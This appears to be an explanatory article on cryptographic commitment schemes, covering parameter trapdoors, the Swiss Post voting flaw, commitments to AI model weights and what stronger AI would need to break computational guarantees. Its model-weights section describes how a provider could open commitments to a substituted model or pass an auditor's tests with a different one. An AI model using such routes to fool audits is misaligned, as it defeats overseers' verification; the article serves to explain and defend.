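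Past commitments are also exposed, but differently in the two schemes. A receiver who kept an ElGamal commitment for ten years can read it as soon as x becomes known, even if the sender never opened it. An old Pedersen commitment stays hidden forever, but a sender who has not yet opened it can now open it to any value. If the sender opened it years ago, a second opening may cause a dispute about the record, but it cannot change a sale that has already gone through. Pedersen includes this time limit in the assumption, which is that the dealer cannot find the logarithm before handing out the last share.

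Choosing a new h for every sale would limit the damage from a stolen x to one sale. It would not help much against a fast algorithm for discrete logarithms, which would work on any h in the group. That risk is no longer remote for elliptic-curve groups, which recent discoveries announced by the US National Security Agency have weakened, according to Wang's *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026). However, int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) points out that no public paper yet explains how.

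### Who may choose h?

The trapdoor in both schemes is x, the exponent in h = g^x. A party that picks x first and then publishes h knows the trapdoor, and h looks the same as an honestly chosen random element, so it matters a great deal who chooses h.

In the Pedersen scheme, the receiver can safely choose h. In lecture notes from MIT, the receiver picks a random exponent x, publishes the resulting h and keeps x secret, because the sender must never learn it. Knowing x does not help the receiver learn the committed value, because C is still uniformly distributed.

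However, the sender has to check the h it receives. If h = 1, then h^r is always 1 and the commitment is just g^m, which the AI could look up at once. A bad choice that is harder to spot in the toy example is h = 22, which equals −1 modulo 23 and is not a power of 2. Then h^r is either 1 or −1, so C is either g^m or −g^m, and squaring C removes the sign. If the person seals 7, the square of C is 8 = 2^3 whatever r was, so 2m leaves remainder 3 when divided by 11 and m must be 7.

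The sender can rule out both tricks by checking that h is not 1 and that h^n = 1. In the example, 3^11 = 1, but 22^11 = 22, so the sender would reject 22. Every element that passes is a generator, so the proof of perfect hiding holds even if the receiver chose h maliciously. Damgård and Nielsen describe a similar failure in a scheme based on RSA, where the receiver can build a key that lets it read every committed bit if the sender accepts 2 as the exponent.

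In the ElGamal scheme, the sender can safely choose h because binding is perfect for every h, so even a sender who knows x cannot open a commitment in a second way. A receiver who chose h could use x to read the commitments. The receiver should check that g generates the group, since with g = 1 the first part of every commitment would be 1 and would determine nothing.

Pedersen and ElGamal commitments both follow Damgård and Nielsen's general rule that the party with only computational protection generates the parameters and the party with unconditional protection checks them.

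In the machine sale, if both sides use the Pedersen scheme, neither can be trusted to choose one h for both commitments, so each should commit under an h the other chose. If the person uses the Pedersen scheme and the AI uses the ElGamal scheme, the AI can choose a single h for both. The AI receives the Pedersen commitment and sends the ElGamal one, so the trapdoor doesn't let it read the person's price or change its own. The person only has to check that g and h are valid.

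Sometimes no party is suitable to choose h, for example when the whole public should be able to check a commitment. Pedersen suggests a trusted centre or a coin-flipping protocol among the participants. Today people usually derive h from a hash function, so that everyone can see how it was chosen. A procedure from the US standards agency NIST hashes a public seed, such as the name of an election, together with a counter. It then raises the result to a fixed power, which moves it into the right group. In the toy example the fixed power is 2, so if the hash gives 7, then h = 7² = 49 = 3.

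Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* why this leaves no trapdoor. An observer learns nothing more from the 7 than from the 3, because anyone can compute the square roots of 3, which are 7 and 16. To find x, the observer still has to solve the discrete logarithm problem.

### The Swiss Post voting system

In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) report that a voting system meant for Swiss elections let the wrong party generate the parameters. Scytl had written the software, and Swiss Post planned to offer it to the cantons. The researchers examined a copy of the source code, which Swiss law required to be public.

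Before anyone counts the votes, four servers shuffle and re-encrypt them one after another, so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. A dishonest server could replace votes during the shuffle. Each server therefore has to publish a proof that its output contains the same votes as its input. The proofs use an extended Pedersen commitment, which seals a whole list of values a₁, …, aₙ at once:

C = H^r · G₁^a₁ · G₂^a₂ · … · Gₙ^aₙ.

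Binding requires that the server making the proof knows no discrete logarithm between any two of the generators H, G₁, …, Gₙ. But each server generated its own parameters, and the code made each supposedly random generator by raising a known element to a random exponent. The server therefore had these exponents, which are the trapdoor, in memory every time it generated parameters. A dishonest server could keep them instead of discarding them, and nobody who checked the proof could tell.

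If G₁ = H^e₁, G₂ = H^e₂ and so on, a server that knows these exponents can open the commitment to any other list b₁, …, bₙ by revealing

r′ = r + e₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + eₙ(aₙ − bₙ).

With only one value, this is the false opening from the toy example, where H = 3 and G₁ = 2 = 3^7, so e₁ = 7. Changing the price from 7 to 2 gives r′ = 4 + 7 × 5 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11.

Lewis and colleagues described two ways to turn this into election fraud. In the first, the first server in the chain replaces votes and produces a proof that passes every check. To do this, it needs the random numbers that voters' computers used to encrypt the votes the attack relies on. It could get these if the computers were infected or used a poor random number generator. In the second, the last server doesn't need these numbers because it can decrypt the votes before shuffling them. It can add a vote for a particular candidate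 to every ballot, but only if voters may support several candidates and the number that encodes that candidate happens to suit the attack. Otherwise, it can still spoil ballots with unwanted votes.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague also built working examples. In transcripts published with the code, a shuffle turns four votes, for candidates 2, 2, 3 and 7, into votes for 2, 3, 3 and 7. The winner changes from candidate 2 to candidate 3, yet the proof passes verification. A proof made with the trapdoor satisfies every equation that an honestly generated proof does, so better auditing of the same proofs would not have caught this.

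Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni each independently found the same problem. Lewis and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had introduced it deliberately, and thought it entirely consistent with well-intentioned programmers misunderstanding a complex protocol. They also noted that a deliberate back door would look much the same, since the best back doors can be explained away as accidents.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) acknowledged that manipulation could have gone undetected and that the system did not meet the legal requirements. Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* instead stressed that an attacker would have needed control of its secure infrastructure and help from several insiders, and that the new system had never been used in a real vote. The need for insider help is not very reassuring, because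 the proofs were meant to protect the result against dishonest insiders. Swiss Post also disclosed that the error had been found in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it.

An older version, already in use in four cantons, lacked these shuffle proofs and so did not have this flaw. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*, it was still unavailable for the vote of 19 May 2019 because of a separate flaw in the checks that let voters confirm their own votes.

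Scytl had a formal security proof for the system, and Lewis and colleagues had no reason to think that the proof contained a mistake. However, it assumed that the shuffle proofs were sound and did not model how the servers generated their parameters. Scytl later said that code for generating the parameters properly had been in the system all along. As far as Haines and colleagues know, none of the official auditors had noticed that the system didn't use that code.

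Swiss Post and Scytl switched to the NIST procedure. The researchers considered it appropriate for the commitment parameters and recommended using the same standard to generate the group. They also recommended that everyone who verifies the election check the parameters along with the proofs.

Haines and colleagues then found the same mistake in other voting software. Both versions of a shuffle program in the Stadium project generated their parameters unsafely. UniCrypt, a library from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, was safe for groups of whole numbers but not for elliptic curves, and changing about three lines of code would switch most programs built on it between the two. The elliptic-curve part had been a student project, and as far as the researchers could tell, no real election had used it. Two other systems, CHVote 2.0 and Verificatum, generated their parameters correctly.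 Both methods produce random-looking group elements, so a verifier can't tell from the generators alone which method was used and has to repeat the derivation from the public seed.

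## On which side do commitments built from hash functions fall?

A hash commitment C = H(m, r) can be unconditionally hiding, unconditionally binding or neither, depending mainly on the length of the random string r relative to the output of the hash function H. The counting argument for short digests rules out perfect binding when the inputs are longer than the output, although people often describe hash commitments as perfectly binding. With SHA-256 and a 256-bit random string, neither guarantee is unconditional.

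### How the length of the random string decides

The figures in this subsection are derived in an idealised model, and nobody has proved them for a real hash function. The model treats H as a random function, so each output is an independent, uniformly random string of L bits. The sender commits to a single bit and draws r from the 2^j strings of j bits.

Suppose the sender honestly commits to 0 and sends C. Each of the 2^j candidate openings to 1 produces C with probability 2^(−L), so on average C has 2^(j−L) openings to 1. A sender who plans to cheat from the start can use any collision between an opening to 0 and an opening to 1. There are 2^j × 2^j = 2^(2j) such pairs of openings, so the function contains 2^(2j−L) usable collisions on average.

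| Output | Random string | Average openings of an honest commitment to the other bit | Average usable collisions in the whole function | Unconditional guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 128 bits | 2^(−128) | 1 | Neither |
| 256 bits | 256 bits | 1 | 2^256 | Neither |
| 256 bits | 512 bits | 2^256 | 2^768 | Hiding |
| 512 bits | 128 bits | 2^(−384) | 2^(−256) | Binding |

In the second row, the chance that all 2^256 candidates miss C is (1 − 2^(−256))^(2^256), which is almost exactly 1/e, or about 37%. An honest commitment therefore has an opening to the other bit with probability about 63%. An unbounded sender can guarantee a second opening by picking one of the 2^256 usable collisions before sending anything. Hiding also fails, because an unbounded receiver can count the openings to each bit and guess the bit that has more, which is right about 76% of the time.

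With a 512-bit random string, C has about 2^256 openings to each bit. The two counts are so close that the statistical distance between commitments to 0 and commitments to 1 is about 2^(−129). The commitment is therefore statistically hiding, but an unbounded sender can open it to either bit.

The last row reverses this. Binding is statistical, because the chance that the function contains even one usable collision for a given pair of values is at most 2^(−256). The eleven prices in the machine sale form 55 pairs, which raises the bound only to 55 × 2^(−256). But a receiver who tries all 2^128 random strings for each price will find the committed value.

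For an attacker with limited computing power, the commitments in the last two rows take about the same amount of work to break. Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function takes around 2^128 trials, and so does reading a bit protected by a 128-bit random string. The choice between the two commitments determines whether the receiver or the committer bears that risk.

In general, hiding is unconditional if r is much longer than the output, and binding is unconditional if r is much shorter than half the output. Between these lengths, both guarantees are computational. SHA-256 is a poor choice for unconditional binding, because r would have to be much shorter than 128 bits. With 64 bits, the chance of a usable collision falls to 2^(−128), but the receiver can find the bit by trying all 2^64 values of r, which large computers can now do.

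### Hiding that does not need an ideal hash function

Real hash functions are not random functions, and collision resistance alone does not guarantee that H(m, r) hides m. Prepending the first bit of the input to the output of a collision-resistant function gives a new function that reveals the first bit of m but is still collision-resistant, because any collision in it is also a collision in the original. Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, warn of such leaks and add that an unbounded receiver could compare how many random strings map each message to C. A long r helps only if the function spreads its inputs evenly across its outputs.

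Their construction removes this condition by hashing only the random string. It also uses a universal hash function, a simple random function that needs no hardness assumption. An example is h(r) = Ar + b, where A is a random table of bits, b is a string of bits, and all arithmetic is modulo 2. To commit to m, the sender:

1. picks a long random string r and computes its digest y = H(r);
2. picks A at random and sets b = m − Ar, so that h(r) = m;
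3. sends h and y.

To open the commitment, the sender reveals r. The receiver checks that H(r) = y and computes m = h(r).

Suppose H has 256-bit outputs and m is a price written in 4 bits. The construction then uses a 1,036-bit r. The digest reveals at most 256 bits of information about r, which typically leaves about 2^780 candidates, and h distributes these almost evenly over the 16 possible messages. Halevi and Micali prove that the distributions of commitments to any two messages are within a statistical distance of less than 2^(−256), however uneven H's outputs are. A sender who wants to open one commitment to two messages needs two different strings r and r′ with the same digest, so binding depends on H's collision resistance.

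For a long message, the sender commits to the message's 256-bit digest instead. The commitment then takes about 2,300 bits, or 288 bytes, however long the message is.

Damgård, Pedersen and Pfitzmann (1996), in *Statistical Secrecy and Multi-Bit Commitments*, reach the same goal with a commitment of only 256 bits. They had presented the scheme in preliminary form in 1993, and they write that Halevi and Micali later rediscovered it, apparently without knowing of the earlier work. The receiver first chooses the hash function H. To commit to x, the sender picks a random 768-bit string y and a universal hash function f with 256-bit outputs, and sends

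C = H(f, H(y), H(x) XOR f(y)).

XOR adds two strings bit by bit modulo 2. The string f(y) masks the digest of x, much as the secret number masked the price in the remainder example. Even a receiver who saw everything inside the outer hash would know at most 256 of the 768 bits in y. The function f extracts 256 bits from the remaining 512 or more, and the surplus makes f(y) almost uniformly random. Damgård and colleagues prove that the receiver learns at most 2^(−255) bits of information about x. A sender who can open the commitment to two different values has found a collision in one of the three uses of H. Committing and opening take 320 bytes in total, plus the message itself.

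Both constructions therefore fall on the same side as the Pedersen scheme, but their hiding is statistical rather than perfect. Halevi and Micali note that collision resistance is also necessary for a one-message scheme that protects the sender against an unbounded receiver and has commitments shorter than the message.

### Naor's scheme puts binding on the unconditional side

*Bit commitment using pseudorandomness* (Naor, 1991) gives a scheme with the opposite division of guarantees. The scheme uses a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a random n-bit seed into a 3n-bit string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one.

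1. The receiver picks a random 3n-bit string R and sends it.
2. The sender picks a random n-bit seed s. It sends C = G(s) to commit to 0, or C = G(s) XOR R to commit to 1.
3. To open the commitment, the sender reveals the bit and s, and the receiver repeats the calculation.

A sender can open C both ways only if some seeds s and s′ satisfy G(s) = G(s′) XOR R, or equivalently R = G(s) XOR G(s′). There are 2^(2n) pairs of seeds, so at most 2^(2n) of the 2^(3n) possible strings R allow cheating. The receiver picks one of these strings with probability at most 2^(2n)/2^(3n) = 2^(−n). With n = 128, R has 384 bits and the probability is at most 2^(−128), whatever the sender's computing power. R has to be longer than 2n bits, because with exactly 2n bits this argument would give a bound of 1.

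A toy generator with 2-bit seeds shows the count:

| Seed s | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(s) | 010011 | 101110 | 001101 | 110100 |

The six pairs of different seeds give six different XORs, and a seed paired with itself gives 000000. So 7 of the 64 possible strings R allow cheating, well below the bound of 16. If the receiver sends 011110, one of these seven, the sender can reply with 010011, which equals both G(00) and G(10) XOR R. If the receiver sends 011001 instead, no reply has two openings.

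Hiding is computational. A uniformly random string stays uniformly random after an XOR with any fixed R, so a receiver who could tell G(s) from G(s) XOR R could also tell the generator's output from a random string. This holds even if the receiver chooses R dishonestly. An unbounded receiver can break hiding by trying all 2^n seeds.

The calculation matches the earlier one for a random function with 384-bit outputs and 128-bit random strings, which also gives 2^(−128). Naor's proof gets its randomness from R, so it needs no idealised hash function. The receiver must therefore choose R or trust whoever does, because a sender who chose it could set R = G(s) XOR G(s′) and open the commitment to either bit. With Pedersen and ElGamal commitments, by contrast, the party with unconditional protection only has to check the parameters. In Naor's scheme that party is the receiver, who can't efficiently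 check whether a given R allows both openings.

Once the receiver has picked a good R, every later commitment that uses it is also binding. The person and the AI could seal a 4-bit price with four such commitments, totaling 192 bytes. For long messages, Naor's version with an error-correcting code keeps the commitment within a constant factor of the message length.

### One-way functions suffice for both kinds

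A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a random input. Any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator, and hence Naor's two-message scheme, which is statistically binding. Haitner and colleagues later proved, in 2009, that one-way functions also suffice for statistical hiding. One-way functions are necessary too, since every commitment scheme, even one that is only computationally hiding and computationally binding, implies that they exist. So neither statistical binding nor statistical hiding needs a stronger assumption, but the known constructions of statistically hiding commitments from one-way functions need far more interaction.

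The simplest of these starts from a one-way permutation π, a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings onto themselves without collisions. Naor, Ostrovsky and colleagues introduced the procedure, which Wee (2007) describes in *One-Way Permutations, Interactive Hashing and Statistically Hiding Commitments*. The sender picks a random string σ and computes y = π(σ). The receiver then asks n − 1 independent questions, one at a time, about whether the sum of certain bits of y is odd or even. After the last answer, exactly two strings are consistent with all the answers. The sender knows which of them is y and uses its position in the pair to mask the committed bit.

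With n = 3 and y = 101, suppose the receiver asks for the sum of the first two bits and then for the sum of the last two. Both answers are odd, so y is either 010 or 101. The two are equally likely to the receiver, so the bit stays perfectly hidden. To open the commitment the other way, the sender would need a string that π maps to 010. The sender must not know both questions in advance, because it would then know that the two final strings differ in every bit and could look for a suitable pair of inputs before answering.

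Sending several answers together reduces the number of rounds to about n/log n. A general one-way function needs more work. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (Haitner, Reingold and colleagues, 2020) uses a generator that outputs f(x) one bit at a time, followed by x. Suppose f is a permutation and a cheating generator could choose every bit of f(x) freshly and still finish with a valid x. Then anyone could invert f on a given string by rerunning the generator at each bit until it matched, which takes about two tries per bit. So a cheater has at least log n bits less freedom than the n bits of randomness in an honest run suggest. Repetition and hashing turn this difference into a commitment whose value the receiver cannot guess and the sender cannot change. The commitment takes on the order of (n/log n)² rounds. For n = 256, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,000 rounds, compared with 32 for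 a permutation and two messages for Naor's scheme.

Many of these rounds are unavoidable for a large class of constructions called *fully black-box*. These constructions use the one-way function only by calling it, and their security proofs use an attacker in the same way. *Finding Collisions in Interactive Protocols* proves that every such construction of statistically hiding commitments from one-way permutations needs at least on the order of n/log n rounds. This bound applies to permutations that resist polynomial-time attacks, and it drops to a constant if inverting them takes exponential time.

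Collision-resistant hashing avoids the problem because the two constructions above need only one message once the parties have a hash function. *Distributional Collision Resistance Beyond One-Way Functions* (2021) builds a scheme with a constant number of rounds from the weaker assumption that there are functions for which it is hard to produce a random collision, even if some particular collision is easy to find.

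Statistical binding also faces a barrier, though a smaller one. Chung, Lin and Mahmoody, in *Black-Box Separations for Non-Interactive Commitments in a Quantum World*, recall that classical parties cannot build a one-message commitment from a general one-way function in a black-box way. This is why Naor's scheme, which assumes only a one-way function, needs the receiver's message R.

### Committing to the weights of an AI model

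A company that runs an AI model (the sender) can commit to the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and later prove to a customer (the receiver) that an answer came from those weights. Most current systems commit with a short string, so the customer's protection against a switched model is computational.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which presents a proof system for DeepSeek models, describes the published commitment as a hash "uniquely representing the model's parameters". A 256-bit digest cannot uniquely represent a 26-gigabyte file, the size of a model with 13 billion 16-bit weights. However, nobody knows how to find a second file with the same digest.

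The second file can be a working model. Suppose a company publishes the digest of one model and later wants to run another. By changing the lowest-order bits of 512 weights in the second model, it can make 2^512 versions that behave almost identically. If the hash acts as a random function, about 2^256 of these versions have the published digest. The adjustable bits serve as r in the third row of the table. A computationally unbounded company could find a matching version, but a bounded one would need around 2^256 trials to match an existing digest, or 2^128 if it prepared both models before publishing.

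A plain digest doesn't hide the model either, because it includes no random string. Anyone who suspects that a company is serving a public model can hash the public file and compare the digests. Sometimes this is the purpose, as in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), where secure hardware hashes the weights with SHA-256 at startup and signs the digest so that a verifier can check it against the expected one. The same design also fixes each party's private input by a digest. If that input were a price and the digest covered nothing else, hashing eleven candidate prices would reveal it.

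A Merkle tree lets the company open part of the data. The company hashes each piece, then hashes the digests in pairs, and continues until one digest, the root, remains. With pieces of 1,000 bytes, the 26-gigabyte model has 26 million pieces and the tree has 25 levels. To open one piece, the company must also send 25 digests, which add 800 bytes. Two different openings of the same piece would give a collision somewhere on the way to the root, so binding is again computational.

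*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses such a tree to check answers with little computation. The company commits to every intermediate value the model computes. The customer then follows a random path from the output back to the input, and at each step checks one value against the committed weights and the values that feed into it. This reduces the company's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the checks detected substituted models and several attempts at forgery. But the test depends on the company fixing all the values before it learns the path. A company that could find collisions could wait for the path and then open values that fit. The protocol also reveals the opened values, so it does not keep the model fully secret.

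Polynomial commitments treat the weights as the coefficients or values of a polynomial, and let the company prove the polynomial's value at a chosen point without revealing the rest. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that combine these commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. Some compute the commitment as a weighted sum of points on an elliptic curve, like the extended Pedersen commitment in the Swiss voting system. These can hide perfectly if they include a random term, but their binding fails if the company can compute discrete logarithms. Others use Merkle trees and error-correcting codes instead of elliptic curves, and their binding depends on the hash function. In either case, a company that breaks binding can produce a valid-looking proof for weights other than the ones it published.

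The same is true of training records. Xia and colleagues describe proofs that each update used the committed data and weights. They also describe an audit that takes less computation, in which a committed model must reach a claimed score on inputs that the auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the audit's main operations take 131 seconds on one graphics processor. If the company could open its commitment to more than one model, it could look at the auditor's inputs first and then open a model that does well on them.

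The computation that full proofs require still limits their use. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference, and judged that the method still needed research and development. The speeds that Xia and colleagues list vary widely. One system takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while a newer one from the vendor Attestable handles the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 53 tokens per second.

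Hiding training records also takes more care, because a single record may be easy to guess. Opening one piece of a Merkle tree reveals its neighbour's digest, which an auditor could compare with the digests of documents it suspects the company used. The company can prevent this by sealing each record with a statistically hiding commitment and building the tree from the commitments. Damgård and colleagues prove that the total leak from such commitments is at most the sum of the individual leaks, so 26 million of them would together reveal less than 2^(−229) bits.

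When an auditor chooses which records to open, nobody knows how to prove that standard commitments keep the unopened values secret, as Xiao (2012) explains in *On the round complexity of black-box constructions of commitments*. Statistically hiding commitments do keep them secret under one definition of secrecy. Perfectly binding commitments cannot meet the stricter definition that Xiao studies, at least with the usual proof technique.

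A company could instead bind itself unconditionally, but the commitment would be as large as the model. It could mask the weights with the output of a pseudorandom generator, give the masked file to the auditor, and commit to the generator's 128-bit seed with Naor's scheme. The seed commitment takes about 6 kilobytes and fixes the seed except with probability 2^(−128). The seed and the masked file together fix every weight. The auditor would have to store 26 gigabytes for each version of the model, or 26 terabytes for a training run with 1,000 saved versions. An unbounded auditor could also recover the seed and read the weights.

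## What would a far stronger AI have to do to break the computational half?

An AI would need a new algorithm or a large quantum computer to break the computational half of a commitment. Trying every possibility takes too much energy, however clever the AI is. None of these methods affects the unconditional half, which holds against every attacker.

### Brute force

At the usual sizes, the best general attacks take about 2^128 steps to find a discrete logarithm in a well-chosen elliptic-curve group of 256-bit order, find a collision in SHA-256, or guess the 128-bit seed in Naor's scheme.

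Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. If each step erases only one bit, the totals are:

| Steps | Minimum energy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2^128 | About 10^18 joules | About 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year |
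| 2^256 | About 3 × 10^56 joules | Nearly 3 trillion times the Sun's output over its whole life |

Real machines need far more energy than the first figure, which assumes this minimum. Bitcoin mining hardware, which is specialized for computing SHA-256, uses roughly 15 joules per trillion hashes. At that rate, 2^128 hashes would take about 5 × 10^27 joules, or about eight million years of the world's current energy use. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in theory use less than Landauer's minimum, but nobody has built a useful one.

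Better hardware doesn't help the attacker much either. A machine a trillion times faster offsets 40 of the 128 bits of security, and a designer can restore them by making the hash output ten bytes longer.

So no AI will have literally unlimited computing power. The idealisation is still useful, because a new algorithm can make one particular problem easy to solve, just as unlimited computing power would make all of them easy.

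### Quantum computers

Shor's quantum algorithm, published in 1994, computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time by evaluating the Pedersen formula. In the toy group, a quantum computer would evaluate 2^a · 3^b for all 121 pairs (a, b) in superposition. Because 3 = 2^8, adding 8 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the result unchanged, which is why (7, 4) and (4, 3) both open the commitment 18. A Fourier transform followed by a measurement gives a random pair (c, d) with d = 8c modulo 11, such as (3, 2). Dividing 2 by 3 modulo 11 gives the trapdoor, 8.

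Longer keys are a poor defence, since doubling the length of the group's order makes the attack only about eight times as much work. These groups are secure today because nobody has a large enough quantum computer. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, does not believe one is imminent.

The requirements are falling, though. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) describes new circuits for one part of the computation. One design needs 952,707 Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive basic operation), and another needs 813 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of quantum memory. The researchers stressed that this was not an attack, because the circuits leave out physical error correction and do not implement all of Shor's algorithm. An AI could improve such designs, but it would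 still need someone to build the quantum computer.

Quantum computers weaken hash functions and pseudorandom generators much less. Grover's quantum search algorithm finds a 128-bit seed in about 2^64 steps, which have to run largely one after another, and using a 256-bit seed raises that back to about 2^128. The best known quantum method for finding SHA-256 collisions takes about 2^85 steps and an impractical amount of memory.

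### Lattice commitments

The main replacements for discrete logarithms are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. No efficient quantum algorithm is known for the versions that cryptographers use. A lattice commitment resembles an ElGamal commitment, with matrices in place of powers:

(A·r, B·r + m), with all arithmetic modulo q.

Here A and B are public random matrices, and r is a "short" random vector, for example one whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1. The receiver checks both parts of the opening and that r is short.

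The number of entries in r determines which guarantee is unconditional, much as the length of the random string does for a hash commitment. To illustrate the counting, suppose q is a prime near 2^23, A has 500 rows and B has one. These are not recommended parameters.

With 8,000 entries, there are 3^8,000, or about 2^12,680, possible vectors r, but only about 2^11,523 possible commitments. Each commitment therefore has an enormous number of openings to every price, spread almost evenly, so hiding is statistical. To cheat, a sender must find two short vectors r and r′ with A·r = A·r′. This is the short integer solution problem, which is believed to be hard.

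With 1,500 entries, binding is statistical instead. The difference between two short vectors has entries from −2 to 2, so there are only about 2^3,483 possible differences. A random A sends a given non-zero difference to zero with probability about 2^(−11,500), so the chance that any second opening exists is at most 2^(−8,017). Hiding now depends on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of telling slightly perturbed linear equations from random numbers.

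Designers often build the matrices from repeated algebraic blocks, which makes them smaller and faster to use. These structured lattices have algebraic patterns that an attacker could try to exploit and that unstructured lattices lack.

### What each breakthrough would break

A new classical algorithm could break the same guarantees as a quantum computer. The table shows which guarantee each breakthrough would break. The hash column refers to Halevi and Micali's construction, and the Naor column assumes a pseudorandom generator whose security does not depend on the broken problem.

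| Breakthrough | Pedersen | ElGamal | Hash with long r | Naor | Lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast discrete logarithms | Binding | Hiding | None | None | None |
| Fast hash collisions | None | None | Binding | None | None |
| Fast lattice algorithm | None | None | None | None | Binding if r is long, hiding if r is short |
| P = NP, with a fast algorithm | Binding | Hiding | Binding | Hiding | Binding if r is long, hiding if r is short |

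In every cell, the other guarantee survives, because it does not rest on any hard problem.

Finding one hash collision can be as damaging as learning one discrete logarithm. In Halevi and Micali's scheme, a sender who knows two strings r and r′ with the same digest can choose any two messages and then solve for a universal hash function that maps r to one and r′ to the other. The sender can reuse that collision in every later commitment that computes digests with the same function.

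P = NP is the most sweeping possibility, because every problem whose answers are quick to check would also be quick to solve. Checking an opening is quick, so finding one would be too. An AI with a fast enough algorithm could open a Pedersen commitment to any price, or recover the price from an ElGamal or Naor commitment. But it could not find a second opening where none exists. The common hash commitment, which uses SHA-256 with a 256-bit random string, could lose both of its guarantees, because neither is unconditional.

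Even a proof that P = NP might change nothing in practice. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time, but for n = 256 that is 2^800 steps.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems disproved a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a machine-checked proof on 26 October, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

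The refutation breaks no commitment scheme by itself. It means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, but the exponent can still be huge. Suppose, for illustration, that an algorithm takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps. Writing SHA-256 as a 3-SAT problem takes on the order of 100,000 variables, so the algorithm would need about 2^6,000 steps, far more than the 2^128 of an ordinary collision search. The hypothesis also concerned only the hardest inputs, whereas commitments rely on the assumption that certain problems take impractically long on random inputs. P versus NP is still open.

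The 3-SAT algorithm weakens one argument for optimism. In late November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) argued that proving a widely believed theorem such as the Riemann hypothesis does not break encryption, because an attack needs a new idea. But the 3-SAT algorithm was a new idea of this kind, and it overturned the belief that no such algorithm existed.

### What AI broke in 2026

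The clearest cryptographic attack came in July, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found a way to recover keys in HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the scheme's bits of security. Anthropic's code ran in a few hours against a deliberately weakened version. Doubling the key size would repair HAWK but remove most of its appeal, which was efficiency. Keyfactor reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it.

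HAWK depends on a different lattice problem from the commitments above, so the attack does not carry over to them. How the model found the attack is more worrying, because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics and combined known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, though the scheme had survived two years of expert review.

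The same model made little progress against AES, the standard cipher. It improved a 2013 attack on a 7-round version, while the full cipher has at least 10 rounds. Cryptography Engineering points out that the improved attack still takes 2^89 operations, and that the attacker must first persuade someone to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages under the secret key.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. It applies to the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for key exchange and signatures. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 operations even at the standards' lowest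 security level. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

A panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had received the results two weeks earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic" and notes that Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the algorithm does not break lattice cryptography. The review group expects others to improve the algorithm soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed at the sizes people use.

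There is therefore, if anything, more reason than before to trust a commitment scheme with unstructured matrices. A structured scheme keeps its unconditional half, but there is now less reason to trust its computational half for decades. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had warned that the debate about "module structure" covered only one part of what an attacker might exploit in ML-KEM. It quoted the designers' observation that the best known attacks made no use of the lattice's structure. This is still true at practical sizes, but the new algorithm shows that the structure can be exploited.

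### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director's office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". This announcement was more serious than the papers but much less specific. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

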